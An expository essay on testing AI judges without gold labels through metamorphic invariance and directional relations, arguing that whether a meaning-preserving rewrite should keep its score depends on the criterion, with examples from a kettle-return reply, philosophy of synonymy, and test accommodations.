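# Meaning-preserving transformations and evaluation criteria in tests of AI judges

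## AI judges and tests that need no correct answer

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model that scores or compares texts under an instruction. Developers use judges for reading that people once did, and at volumes that people could not manage. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), developers mainly use judges to assign benchmark scores, select training data, supply the reward signal during training, and help decide whether to deploy a new model or prompt.

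Following an earlier survey, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe a judge as a function in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. It takes a text, a criterion (the property to assess, such as factual accuracy or concision) and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation. In pointwise judging, the model receives one text and returns, for example, a score of 4 out of 5. In pairwise judging, it receives two texts and picks the better one. The rubric is the part of the judge's instruction that states the criterion and its score levels. A rubric for factual accuracy might reserve 5 for answers that agree with a source document throughout and 1 for answers that contradict it on the main point.

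The obvious way to test an AI judge is to compare its output with gold labels, but often there are none. Gold labels are scores or verdicts that people accept as correct, usually because human experts gave them.

### Why gold labels are scarce

Teams often lack labeled data for testing language models, partly because labeling is expensive. Small differences in phrasing can change a model's behavior, and its failures can be rare and subtle, so Terragni (2026) estimates in *From Untestable to Testable* that real confidence often takes tests on millions of inputs, more than anyone can afford to have labeled. He also notes that teams used to collect labeled data to train a system and could hold some back for testing. A team that starts from a pre-trained model skips that step, so it usually has no labeled data for testing.

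Paid labelers may still disagree, because an open-ended question has many acceptable answers and competent readers rank them differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used English school essays that two trained raters had each scored independently. The correlation between their scores ranged from .62 to .77 across four essay sets, which is respectable but well below what we would expect if each essay had a single correct score.

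Human labels also depend on the question the annotators were asked. SummEval is a collection of news summaries with human scores, and researchers have relied heavily on it to show that AI judges agree with people. Its annotators saw five summaries at once and rated fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three later papers asked a judge about fluency. One kept the original definition but added an irrelevant remark about disfluency, one used its own definition, and one gave no definition. The scales also varied: 1 to 3, 1 to 10, 1 to 100, or a choice between two summaries. A judge may therefore disagree with the SummEval labels because it was asked a different question.

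### Reliability and validity

A judge's reliability is whether it gives the same score when it scores the same text again, and its validity is whether the score measures the criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues take these terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, which links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error.

Reliability is cheap to check, because it needs no gold labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing judges, includes a test that duplicates each item and sends the copies to the judge. The content is identical, so any variation in the scores is instability. The share of verdicts that change in such a rerun is the repeat flip rate. (Ready-made coefficients from exam theory are a poor substitute. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), one of them, KR-20, came out at 0.5223 for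 the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and at 0.5231 for gold verdicts with no scoring error in them. The figure mostly reflected the set of responses, and someone who took it for the judge's reliability would have learned almost nothing about the judge.)

Validity is harder to establish than reliability, and good reliability is not evidence of it. Sunkavalli had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1000. Nine judges reached his threshold for dependable scoring with a single call, and the other three reached it with two. But the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below it. The human scores came from online correction platforms and have their own faults, but two judges whose averages differ by 219 points on the same essays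 cannot both be right about the level. Averaging more calls makes each judge's scores more stable but does not correct its leniency or severity. Correlation with the human scores, the usual measure of agreement, would not have revealed the problem either, because it was between .47 and .56 for all twelve judges.

Pairwise judges can also be consistent but biased, since a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly on reruns. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, showing each pair of answers in both orders so that a judge with no position preference would pick the first-listed answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on reruns, but their rates of choosing the first-listed answer were 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from 50%.

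The swapped pairs suggest that a tester without gold labels is not limited to the less interesting property. Norman and colleagues found the position bias without needing to know which answer was better. They needed to know only that an answer's place on the page does not affect its quality.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

Software engineers ran into the same shortage long before language models existed. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle, which is known as the oracle problem.

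Hardly anyone can say what the hundredth significant figure of sin 1.234 should be, but a tester can still test a program that computes sines to that precision. Because sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding allows, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the correct answer.

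The equation is a metamorphic relation: a statement of what must hold between the output for an original input and the output for its transformed version. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication. For a program f and two inputs,

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here R_i is the relation between the inputs (x₂ equals π − x₁), and R_o is the relation that must then hold between the outputs (they are equal). The original input is called the source input, and the transformed one is called the follow-up input. The same relation works for any number of source inputs, so testers need fewer labels.

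The method and its name go back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998). One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the distances. The paper excludes networks with one-way links from this test, a restriction that matters a good deal for judges. In those networks, a correct program may return a different distance after the same swap, and a tester who expected equality would report a bug that does not exist.

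Passing such a test proves less than failing it. A broken program that returns 0 for every input always satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. Equality relations like this one expose outputs that change when they should stay the same. To catch an output that wrongly stays the same, the tester needs another kind of relation, such as the ordering relation that the sine rises as x goes from 0 to π/2.

### From programs to judges

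Researchers in language processing adopted the technique, using relations about words instead of numbers. Cho and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Under their relation, paraphrasing the input should not change the answer. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

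The names that researchers now use for the two kinds of relation come from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a testing method and software tool called CheckList. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, much like a unit test in software. "The company is Australian" should come out as neutral in sentiment.
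- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the prediction alone, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should push the prediction in a known direction. After someone adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

CheckList's minimum functionality tests need labels, but its invariance and directional expectation tests work on unlabeled text. Ribeiro and colleagues say metamorphic testing inspired these two types, and both found many faults in the commercial sentiment services of the time. Google's service changed its prediction in 20.8 percent of the invariance tests that switched locations. Its output became noticeably more positive in 34.6 percent of the directional tests that added a negative phrase.

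Invariance and directional relations also apply to AI judges. J(x, c) is the score a judge gives text x under criterion c, and T(x) is the text after a transformation T, a specified change such as paraphrasing or reformatting. Under an invariance relation, J(T(x), c) should equal J(x, c), within an allowance for the judge's own instability. Under a directional relation, the score should move in a stated direction. Ludwick and Hsiao, whose software writes such tests automatically, give an example for a toxicity judge. The source text is a bland sentence about a neighborhood sustainability program, and the follow-up adds a remark, free of swear words, that compares a residents' association to a daycare room. The toxicity score should not fall by more than a small tolerance.

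That last relation is lenient. A judge that gave every text the same toxicity score would pass it, along with every invariance test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. The judge would fail a stricter relation that required the score to rise.

For the sine program, the rule sin(π − x) = sin x is a theorem, and π − x is exact arithmetic. In every test of this kind on a judge, somebody has to decide that the second text is a paraphrase of the first and that a paraphrase deserves the same score. Either decision can be wrong. When Cho and colleagues examined 937 reported violations by hand, only about 60 percent were genuine faults of the model. Terragni, a co-author of that study, explains that a paraphrase can shift the meaning, a misspelling can happen to produce a different word, and two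 different outputs can both be acceptable.

### A support answer in six versions

For example, a customer asks a shop whether she can return a kettle. The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days with a receipt, and its chatbot replies: "You can return the kettle within 30 days if you have the receipt." A tester wants to know whether the judge that grades such replies can be trusted. The tester has no gold label for this reply, so they write five transformed versions.

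| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | You can return the kettle within 30 days if you have the receipt. |
| Bullet list | You can return the kettle:<br>• within 30 days<br>• if you have the receipt |
| Casual tone | Yeah, no worries, you can bring the kettle back within 30 days as long as you've got the receipt! |
| Typos | You can retrun the kettel within 30 days if you have the reciept. |
| Padding | You can return the kettle within 30 days if you have the receipt. So if you have the receipt, you can return the kettle, as long as you do so within 30 days. |
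| German | Sie können den Wasserkocher innerhalb von 30 Tagen zurückgeben, wenn Sie den Kassenbon haben. |

The customer's question, the policy and the rubric stay fixed, and only the reply changes. A customer who can read the reply learns the same two conditions, 30 days and a receipt, from each version. A version that said 90 days should score lower than the original under a factual accuracy rubric, and the tester can say this without deciding whether the original deserves a 4 or a 5.

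The five rewrites are less straightforward. Suppose the judge gives the original a 5 and the casual version a 3. If the tester has specified an invariance relation, which requires equal scores, the judge fails the test. But the lower score may be a fair response to the rubric, since a change can be irrelevant to one criterion and matter for another, as Ludwick and Hsiao point out for formatting. The tester therefore has to determine which of the five versions should receive the same score as the original before using any of these pairs as a test.

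## Same meaning and same score: why the criterion decides

All five rewrites keep the facts of the kettle reply. To decide which of them should also keep its score, the tester has to compare correct scores. Let q_c(y) be the correct score of a text y under criterion c, meaning the score that a gold label would record if anyone had produced one. A transformation T is criterion-preserving for c at y when

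$$q_c(T(y)) = q_c(y)$$

As with the sine program, a tester can often see that the two scores are equal without knowing either. The definition also allows for disagreement among graders. If competent graders could defend either a 4 or a 5 for a text, q_c(y) can stand for that range, and T preserves the criterion when the range stays the same.

A content-preserving transformation leaves the facts and claims of a text unchanged, whatever property the judge assesses. Whether it is also criterion-preserving depends on that property and on the particular text. A test can fairly hold a judge to an invariance relation only when the original and transformed texts have the same correct score.

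### One reply under four criteria

Which texts deserve the same score depends on the criterion. If the criterion is factual accuracy, the kettle reply should get the same score as its German translation and a different score from a reply that gives the false figure of 90 days. If the criterion is "answer in English", the two English replies should get the same score and the translation a different one.

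The table compares the correct score of each rewrite with that of the original. In it, accuracy means agreement with the shop's policy, professionalism means writing to a customer as a careful employee would, and concision means using no more words than the message needs. "Answer in English" is scored pass or fail.

| Version | Factual accuracy | Professionalism | Concision | Answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
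| Bullet list | Same | Depends on the shop's style | Same | Same |
| Casual tone | Same | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Typos | Same | Lower | Same | Same |
| Padding | Same | Probably lower | Lower | Same |
| German | Same | Depends on the customer | Same | Fail |

If the judge scores factual accuracy, the tester can use all five pairs as invariance tests. The bullet list is slightly ambiguous, though, because a hasty reader could take its two bullets as alternatives and conclude that a receipt is enough on day 45. If the judge scores concision, two of the five pairs are bad invariance tests. The original has 13 words, the casual version 19 and the padded version 33, so a good judge should score both versions lower than the original.

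The professionalism column is the hardest to fill in. Some shops want bullet points and others want full sentences. The German reply uses the polite form of address and would suit a German customer, but it would look careless to someone who wrote in English and reads only English. The word "professionalism" does not determine the answers here, so a tester has to get them from the rubric or the shop.

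A judge that gives the original a 5 and the casual version a 3 has made an error if it was scoring accuracy. If it was scoring professionalism, it was right to lower the score, and the tester can only question whether two points is too much.

### The same change on different texts and scales

The same transformation can change how well one text meets a criterion but not another. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test suite for judges in several languages, includes a transformation that shuffles sentences to test whether judges notice incoherence. Shuffling barely affects the coherence of five unrelated tips for looking after a kettle, but it makes five steps for descaling one less coherent. A judge of coherence should therefore change its score only for the steps.

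Code offers a cleaner example. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score responses and often supply the training signal for another model. They took pairs of a good and a bad program from an existing benchmark and appended each program to the other. This does not change what the programs do, because every Python program in that benchmark ends with a return statement and Python never runs the code after it. Without a return statement, the added code could change the output. Even when the output stays the same, the program now contains dead code, which should lower its score under a criterion such as readability.

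The score scale matters too, because a change in quality alters the correct score only if it crosses a boundary between score levels. Suppose the quality of a set of texts is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a clumsy paraphrase lowers each text's quality by 0.05. A scale with k equally wide levels has k − 1 boundaries, and the paraphrase moves the 5 percent of texts just above each boundary down a level. The correct score therefore changes for 5 percent of the texts on a pass/fail scale and 25 percent on a six-level scale. A flawless judge would change five times as many scores on the six-level scale and so look less consistent, even though the paraphrase did the same damage.

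Something like this may lie behind a result in *Judge Reliability Harness*, which found judges fairly steady on two safety benchmarks with yes/no verdicts but much less steady on PERSUADE, a collection of school students' argumentative essays scored from 1 to 6. In the paraphrase test on ten of these essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score only 40 percent of the time. The paper attributes this fragility to the number of score levels. A finer scale leaves more room for random error, but it also means that more small differences in quality change the correct score. Graders score PERSUADE essays on the quality of the writing, so GPT-4o mini's paraphrases may well have changed the scores some essays deserved.

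So a tester who asks whether T preserves c has to include the score levels in c. The casual kettle reply and the original might both pass a pass/fail check of professionalism, while the casual one still deserves a lower mark out of five.

### The argument against a universal list

A fixed list of harmless changes is convenient because a tester can run it on any judge without considering the rubric. The harness has such a list, covering layout, paraphrase and length, and describes these changes as not affecting quality. The argument against requiring every judge to pass such a list is as follows.

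1. A judge of criterion c should track q_c, the correct score under that criterion.
2. It must therefore be free to change its score when q_c changes.
3. Every ordinary content-preserving change to a text alters q_c for some ordinary criterion, at least for some texts.
4. So no list of such changes can be a list of invariance tests for every judge.

A perfect judge has J(y, c) = q_c(y) for every text y and criterion c. By the claim about ordinary criteria, for any transformation T on the list there is a criterion c and a text y for which q_c(T(y)) differs from q_c(y). The perfect judge gives these two texts different scores and fails the test. A judge that passes gives them the same score, so at least one of its scores is wrong. When the tester has chosen the wrong relation, then, equal outputs reveal an error, as unequal outputs do in the usual metamorphic test.

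#### Should a judge track its criterion?

Judges should apply the criterion they are given, but many do this badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, with responses from the models Gemma and LLaMA. The experimenters kept each conversation and response the same but reversed the meaning of the rubric, so that whatever had earned a pass should now earn a fail. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2 percent of those with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, and the experimenters checked them only qualitatively. Some of the unchanged verdicts may therefore be due to faulty reversals, but this seems unlikely to explain most of them. A judge that ignores its rubric to this extent could still do well on invariance tests, which is a reason to want tests that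 depend on the criterion.

A judge still has to track q_c when people want it to overlook real differences in quality, because they are choosing what c is. A school, for example, might not want spelling to count against pupils who are still learning English. The school has then chosen a criterion that excludes spelling, and under that criterion a misspelled essay and its corrected version have the same correct score.

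#### Could a weaker requirement work for every judge?

Keeping the list but allowing small differences in score would solve only part of the problem. A tolerance of one point would excuse a judge of professionalism that took a point off for typos. It would not cover the German reply under "answer in English", where the correct verdict changes from pass to fail. A tolerance wide enough to allow that change would let through almost any error.

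Wu and colleagues propose a better repair. They point out that wrapping a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a lower score. So they mostly stop comparing scores. They transform both responses in a pair and require only that the reward model RM still prefer the same one:

$$RM(x, a) > RM(x, b) \iff RM(x', a') > RM(x', b')$$

Here x is the prompt, a is the better response, b is the worse one, and the prime marks the transformed versions. The double arrow means that either both inequalities hold or neither does. This relation concerns only ranking, so it does not matter how many points a response should lose for the quotation marks, as long as both responses lose the same number.

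That condition often holds, but it depends on the criterion and the pair. One *reWordBench* transformation minifies Python programs by renaming variables to single letters and removing unneeded spaces. Wu and colleagues reason that this doesn't change what the programs do and harms the style of both equally. If the criterion is whether the code works, the ranking should certainly stay the same. But if the criterion is readability, and one program won because of its helpful variable names, minification removes that advantage and a good judge may see a tie. Ranking relations suit more judges than equal scores do, but no fixed list of ranking relations suits every judge.

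### Is the claim about ordinary criteria trivial?

Anyone can invent a criterion that a given change affects. If the criterion is "contains an even number of letters", adding one letter to any text changes its score. If such criteria counted, the third step of the argument would be true of every visible change, and we would learn nothing from it about the judges people use.

The word "ordinary" rules these out by limiting the claim to criteria that somebody has a practical reason to put in a rubric. The limit is vague, but it makes the claim falsifiable, and a tester has to check the claim for each change. The table already gives realistic criteria for tone, typos, padding and translation. For bullet points, a shop that answers customers by text message has good reason to require plain sentences. Many ordinary criteria are sensitive to paraphrase. For example, a publisher may need a certain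 reading level, and a bank may need its staff to repeat the approved wording of a warning.

The correct response to a change in length depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao note that extra relevant detail should lower a concision score but raise a coverage score if it supplies something important that was missing. No single expected relation fits both, so a test labeled "verbosity" has no correct answer until the tester names the criterion. Published test suites set different expectations. The harness expands or compresses a response and requires the score to stay the same. *BabelJudge* appends repeated sentences and treats the longer text as strictly worse, so it counts a preference for that text as length bias. These are different edits, and each expectation is reasonable for some judges. But a judge scoring only accuracy would be right to give the padded text the same score as the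 original, because repeating a true sentence does not make it less true.

Ludwick and Hsiao also give a rough idea of how often a fixed list goes wrong. They paired the harness's seven test recipes with five criteria (faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity). Ten of the 35 pairings, more than a quarter, did not fit what the judge was supposed to measure. GPT-5.2 made these decisions using three votes and no human check, so the exact count deserves some caution. The count also depends on the choice of criteria, and including concision might have produced more misfits. Still, most of the pairings were sound, and someone who tests only accuracy judges could use a fixed list for years without noticing a problem.

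### Changes that suit nearly every judge

Some tests do seem to apply almost everywhere, the most convincing being the order swap that exposes position bias in pairwise judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains how to interpret the result. If the judge picks the response displayed first after the swap with probability p, it picks the originally first response with probability 1 − p. A judge without a position preference should pick the originally first response with the same probability before and after the swap.

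Swapping the order of the two responses works for so many criteria because it leaves both texts unchanged. If a criterion gives each text a separate score, the swap cannot change the scores or the winner. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as an instruction to choose the first response in a tie, or a response that refers to "the answer above".

The same paper also varies the rubric, which is less safe. On two of its benchmarks, it combines the two orders with a standard, a strict and an evidence-first rubric, and compares five of the six resulting conditions with the original. Four of those five comparisons change the rubric. A strict rubric may rightly favor a plain, well-supported answer over a richer one with an unsupported claim, so a changed verdict in those four comparisons need not be an error.

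Small edits to the judge's instruction are another good candidate, since a typo in the instruction cannot make an essay better or worse. The correct score stays the same as long as the edited instruction still states the same criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms for verbs and adjectives as minimal edits that a reliable judge should withstand. It treats an instruction with reworded sentences or reordered rubric items as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. This seems about right for typos and line breaks, but synonyms are riskier because rubrics rely largely on adjectives. If an edit replaces "concise" with "short", a thorough 300-word answer with no wasted words may rightly lose points.

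Reruns, order swaps and typos in the instruction do not change the scored text, so they are not counterexamples to a claim about changes to a text. Invisible changes to the text are closer to being counterexamples. If a criterion concerns what a person gets from reading a reply on a screen, a change that nobody can see on the screen cannot affect how well the reply meets it. For example, an extra space at the end of a line should not affect scores on criteria as different as accuracy and tone.

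But people are not the only readers of what language models write. Adding spaces at the start of a line is one of the harness's layout changes. In an essay, it is a minor oddity. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block of code the line belongs to:

```python
total = 0
for price in [20, 5, 10]:
    total += price
print(total)
```

This program prints 35. Indenting the last line, `print(total)`, by four spaces makes it part of the loop, and the program prints 20, 25 and 35. If the line is indented by two spaces instead, Python can't run the program. A judge of whether the code works should change its score in both cases.

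Look-alike characters raise the same problem, but the change is invisible. Wu and colleagues replace some Latin letters with characters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e". A person reading a product description would not notice the swap, but in a web address it can lead to a different site, and in a program it can turn one variable into two. Even a space at the end of a line matters when other software compares the reply with an expected string character by character. A tester can therefore reasonably require any judge whose criterion concerns human readers to give the same score after an invisible change, but when the text is meant for a machine, the tester should first check whether the change affects how the machine handles it.

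### Would strict synonymy rescue the list?

One could also defend a universal list by arguing that the paraphrases only roughly preserve meaning, and that a list limited to exact synonyms would be safe for every judge.

Bhagat and Hovy (2013) note in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that the logical definition of a paraphrase requires identical meaning, while linguists accept approximate sameness. They use the term quasi-paraphrase for sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and list 25 operations that produce them. Their definition deliberately ignores differences in the speaker's attitude, so "Their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" count as quasi-paraphrases, although only the first would be acceptable to a school's press office.

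Bhagat and Hovy then asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases, using ten sentence pairs for each operation. The approval rates ranged from 30 percent for swapping a device with its operator ("The pilot took off" for "The plane took off") to 100 percent for two of the operations. Several popular operations would ruin an accuracy test:

| Operation | Example from the paper | Approval |
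|---|---|---|
| Approximate numbers | "At least 23" soldiers killed becomes "about 25" | 95% |
| Change of modality | "Google must buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube" | 80% |
| Semantic implication | "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube" | 70% |

The approval rates describe the operations, not these particular sentences, and ten pairs per operation is a small sample. But a tool that learned to paraphrase from such pairs could easily turn a negotiation into a purchase, and a judge of accuracy would be right to lower the score. The mix of operations also differs between collections. In a sample of 30 sentence pairs from each of two corpora, operations that rely on outside knowledge, such as replacing "the government" with "Bush", made up 6 percent of the changes in one and 32 percent in the other. Testers who treat "a paraphrase" as one transformation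 may therefore be running quite different tests.

Stricter paraphrases would solve this problem for accuracy judges, but even an exact match in meaning cannot guarantee the same score when the criterion is about something other than meaning. The two operations with 100 percent approval show this. One removes or restores repeated words, as when "Pat can run fast and Chris can run fast, too" becomes "Pat can run fast and Chris can, too". The other exchanges a verb and a noun, as when "interrogated the suspects" becomes "subjected the suspects to an interrogation". In both examples the facts stay the same but the length changes, so a concision judge should score the two versions differently.

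The German logician Gottlob Frege had already separated these properties in the nineteenth century. He distinguished the thought a sentence expresses, which determines whether the sentence is true, from its coloring. The chapter *Représentation, coloration et éclairage dans la philosophie du langage de Gottlob Frege* opens with his definition of coloring as the rest of the sentence's content. For Frege, "cur" has the same sense as "dog", and "John loves Mary" expresses the same thought as "Mary is loved by John". He knew that the choice between such sentences can matter a great deal in conversation but held that it did not concern logic.

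Frege was interested in truth, so his idea of sameness suits a judge of accuracy well but not a judge of professionalism. If a vet's chatbot writes "Your cur can go home on Tuesday", the customer learns the right day, but the reply deserves a poor score for tone.

A stricter kind of synonymy might include tone and everything else that could matter. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman considered a very strict standard in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he wanted to define sameness of meaning by extension, the things a word applies to. But "unicorn" and "centaur" differ in meaning even though both apply to nothing. Goodman therefore looked at compounds as well. Some pictures are unicorn-pictures but not centaur-pictures, so these compounds apply to different things. He proposed that two terms have the same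 meaning only if they apply to the same things and all their corresponding compounds do too.

No two different expressions can meet this standard. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are the textbook example of synonyms, but the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description. The compounds "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" therefore apply to different things, so the two original terms differ in meaning. The same argument works for any two expressions, and Goodman accepted that no two are synonymous. Expressions can still be alike in meaning to different degrees. Two terms are more alike if the only compounds that distinguish them are dull and artificial.

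A list that required synonymy by Goodman's standard would permit no rewording. The tester could only resubmit the same text, which would measure just the repeat flip rate.

Philosophers have disputed the idea that synonymy is rare. In 1956, Paul Grice and Peter Strawson defended the closely related notion of truth by virtue of meaning alone against an attack by Willard Van Orman Quine. They argued that people grasp the distinction between such truths and ordinary facts well enough before any theory defines it. Goodman, however, had written in a 1947 letter that he could not tell whether a given sentence was true in this way. A tester does not need to settle this dispute. Even if Grice and Strawson are right and many pairs of expressions are synonymous, "interrogated the suspects" and "subjected the suspects to an interrogation" may be one such pair, and a concision judge should still prefer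 the first.

*A reconception of meaning*, a later reply to Goodman, is more useful here. It argues that his proof fails because it in effect accepts quotational contexts, in which the exact words count, while Goodman officially rejected them. The paper openly accepts such contexts and treats synonymy as the degree to which one expression can replace another in the relevant contexts, with identical wording as the limiting case. Bhagat and Hovy reach a similar view from the practical side, concluding that the useful kinds of paraphrase probably depend on the application.

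For an AI judge, the criterion determines which contexts matter. If a bank's rubric requires the approved warning word for word, a chatbot's reply should lose points for using even the closest synonym. But if the rubric covers only factual accuracy, the chatbot can phrase the warning in any way that keeps it true.

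## What a criterion includes and who settles it

A tester can say that a change preserves a criterion only after settling what the criterion covers. For example, until the shop and the tester agree whether professionalism includes spelling, they can't say whether the judge should give the misspelled kettle reply the same score as the original.

### Wording, intent and practice

The tester can look for an answer in the rubric's wording, its author's intent or the practice of human raters, but these can conflict. Suppose the shop's rubric reads "Professional: polite and free of slang". The manager who wrote it wanted replies that would not embarrass the shop and didn't think about spelling. The supervisors who grade the replies ignore typos because customers never complain about them. The misspelled reply is polite and contains no slang. It deserves the same score as the original under the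 rubric's wording and the supervisors' practice, but a lower score under the manager's intent.

The criterion's wording has a clear advantage because the judge receives it, but it can leave cases out. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human examiners with AI judges on essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The scoring rules give 0 to 1 points for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for a correct answer with good reasoning. They do not specify which range applies when the candidate leaves out a decisive legal citation. Three examiners gave one such answer 1, 7 and 8, and three AI judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All six noticed the same problem and disagreed only about how serious it was. The examiners' average is 5.3, so comparing averages would make the judges look accurate, although no examiner gave a score between 2 and 6.

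Human raters often fill such gaps with shared habits, but a judge given only the rubric has no access to those habits. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several AI judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from benchmarks with human labels. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human label for 29.8 percent of the pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.1 percent, while an individual human rater matched the other raters 51.4 percent of the time. On six of the seven sets, every language-model judge also gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch say unstated rating conventions could explain this. Differences in wording may also have contributed, since the judges read rewritten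 rubrics while the raters had the original instructions.

The author can settle a case that the wording leaves open, but may not have foreseen it. The manager may decide what to do about typos only after seeing the misspelled reply. The tester should then ask the manager to add the decision to the rubric instead of marking the judge down for failing to guess it.

Who should settle what a criterion includes depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a judge follows its instructions, the tester should go by the rubric's wording. To find out whether it can replace the supervisors, the tester should go by how they grade, including any habits the rubric doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues, who tested how judges respond when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, left the decision to human annotators and required agreement of at least 0.75 on how an edit should affect the verdict.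 They also warn against going by the size of an edit, because changing a two-word quantifier can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

If the wording doesn't cover a case and competent raters split as the Thai examiners did, there is no expected relation to test. It is better to leave the pair out than to treat the correct score as a range, because almost any score would fall within a range from 1 to 8.

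### Construct-irrelevant variance

Exam designers have argued about such boundaries for decades. In their terms, a test's construct is the property it should measure, which corresponds to a judge's criterion. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out an important part of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also vary reliably with something outside the construct.

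One of Messick's examples is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. A student who knows the subject but reads poorly scores too low, a problem Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when, for example, a student does well on a reading passage because they already know the text.

If a judge of factual accuracy takes a point off the kettle reply for its spelling, the judge's scores contain construct-irrelevant variance, which invariance tests can detect. A judge of professionalism that ignores slang leaves out part of its criterion, and directional tests can detect that error.

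The tester still has to know what is irrelevant, which Messick calls "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes both. A student who loses marks for a muddled explanation therefore has grounds for complaint if the test is meant to measure only knowledge, but not if it is meant to measure mathematical power. What is relevant also depends on how the scores are used. If a college only wants to predict who will do well in a course with heavy reading, difficulty with reading is relevant.

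For Messick, the decision depends on how compelling the evidence and arguments are that a source of variation belongs to the construct, not simply on what the test's author prefers. The shop can therefore settle the dispute about typos without asking who is in charge. If customers trust misspelled replies less, the shop has good reason to include spelling in a criterion meant to protect its reputation, whatever the supervisors usually do.

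### Reading a test aloud

Schools face a practical version of this problem when they change a test for a student with a disability. An accommodation changes how the student takes the test but not the skill it measures, while a modification changes the skill. The same change, such as reading the test aloud, can be an accommodation on one test and a modification on another.

Suppose a student understands spoken English well but struggles to read print. On a 20-question mathematics test, he knows how to solve 16 questions but misreads 6 of those, so he scores 10. When a teacher reads the questions aloud, he scores 16, which is a better measure of his mathematics. On a 20-question reading test, he scores 6 on paper and 15 when the teacher reads everything aloud. If the test should measure whether he can get meaning from print, 6 is the right score, and the 15 mostly reflects his listening.

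easyCBM, a provider of school tests, makes the same distinction in its guidance. Teachers may read mathematics questions aloud word for word, as long as they don't explain any words or hint at the answer with their voice. A teacher who explained the word "perimeter", for example, would be helping with the mathematics. For reading tests, easyCBM advises against helping with words unless the student's individual education plan calls for it, and warns that reading a comprehension test aloud "changes the nature of the test to measure listening".

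Reading a reading test aloud may not always spoil it. Education Week (2010) asked whether hearing the words fundamentally changes such a test and answered "it depends", citing a study of about 2,000 students in Georgia. The study looked for a differential boost, which means giving the accommodation to students with and without disabilities and checking whether those with disabilities gain more. The reasoning is that removing an irrelevant obstacle should mainly help the students it was holding back, whereas making the test easier should help everyone. According to Samuels (2010), in *Special Education Report Roundup*, the researchers, Jennifer Randall and George Engelhard, concluded that reading the test aloud may be valid for younger students with disabilities but may give older ones an unfair advantage.

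Researchers disagree about how strict the check should be. A stricter version requires that students without disabilities gain nothing. Education Week's *NAEP Provides Vehicle for Study of Read-Aloud Option* (2014) reported on a reading test from the U.S. National Assessment of Educational Progress. Native English speakers without disabilities gained from hearing the test, but students with disabilities and English learners gained more. Jamal Abedi, a professor, said the accommodation could still be valid with this pattern, but it would fail the stricter check. Even mathematics tests don't always pass the lenient version, because in some experiments students without learning disabilities gained more from hearing the questions than students with learning disabilities did.

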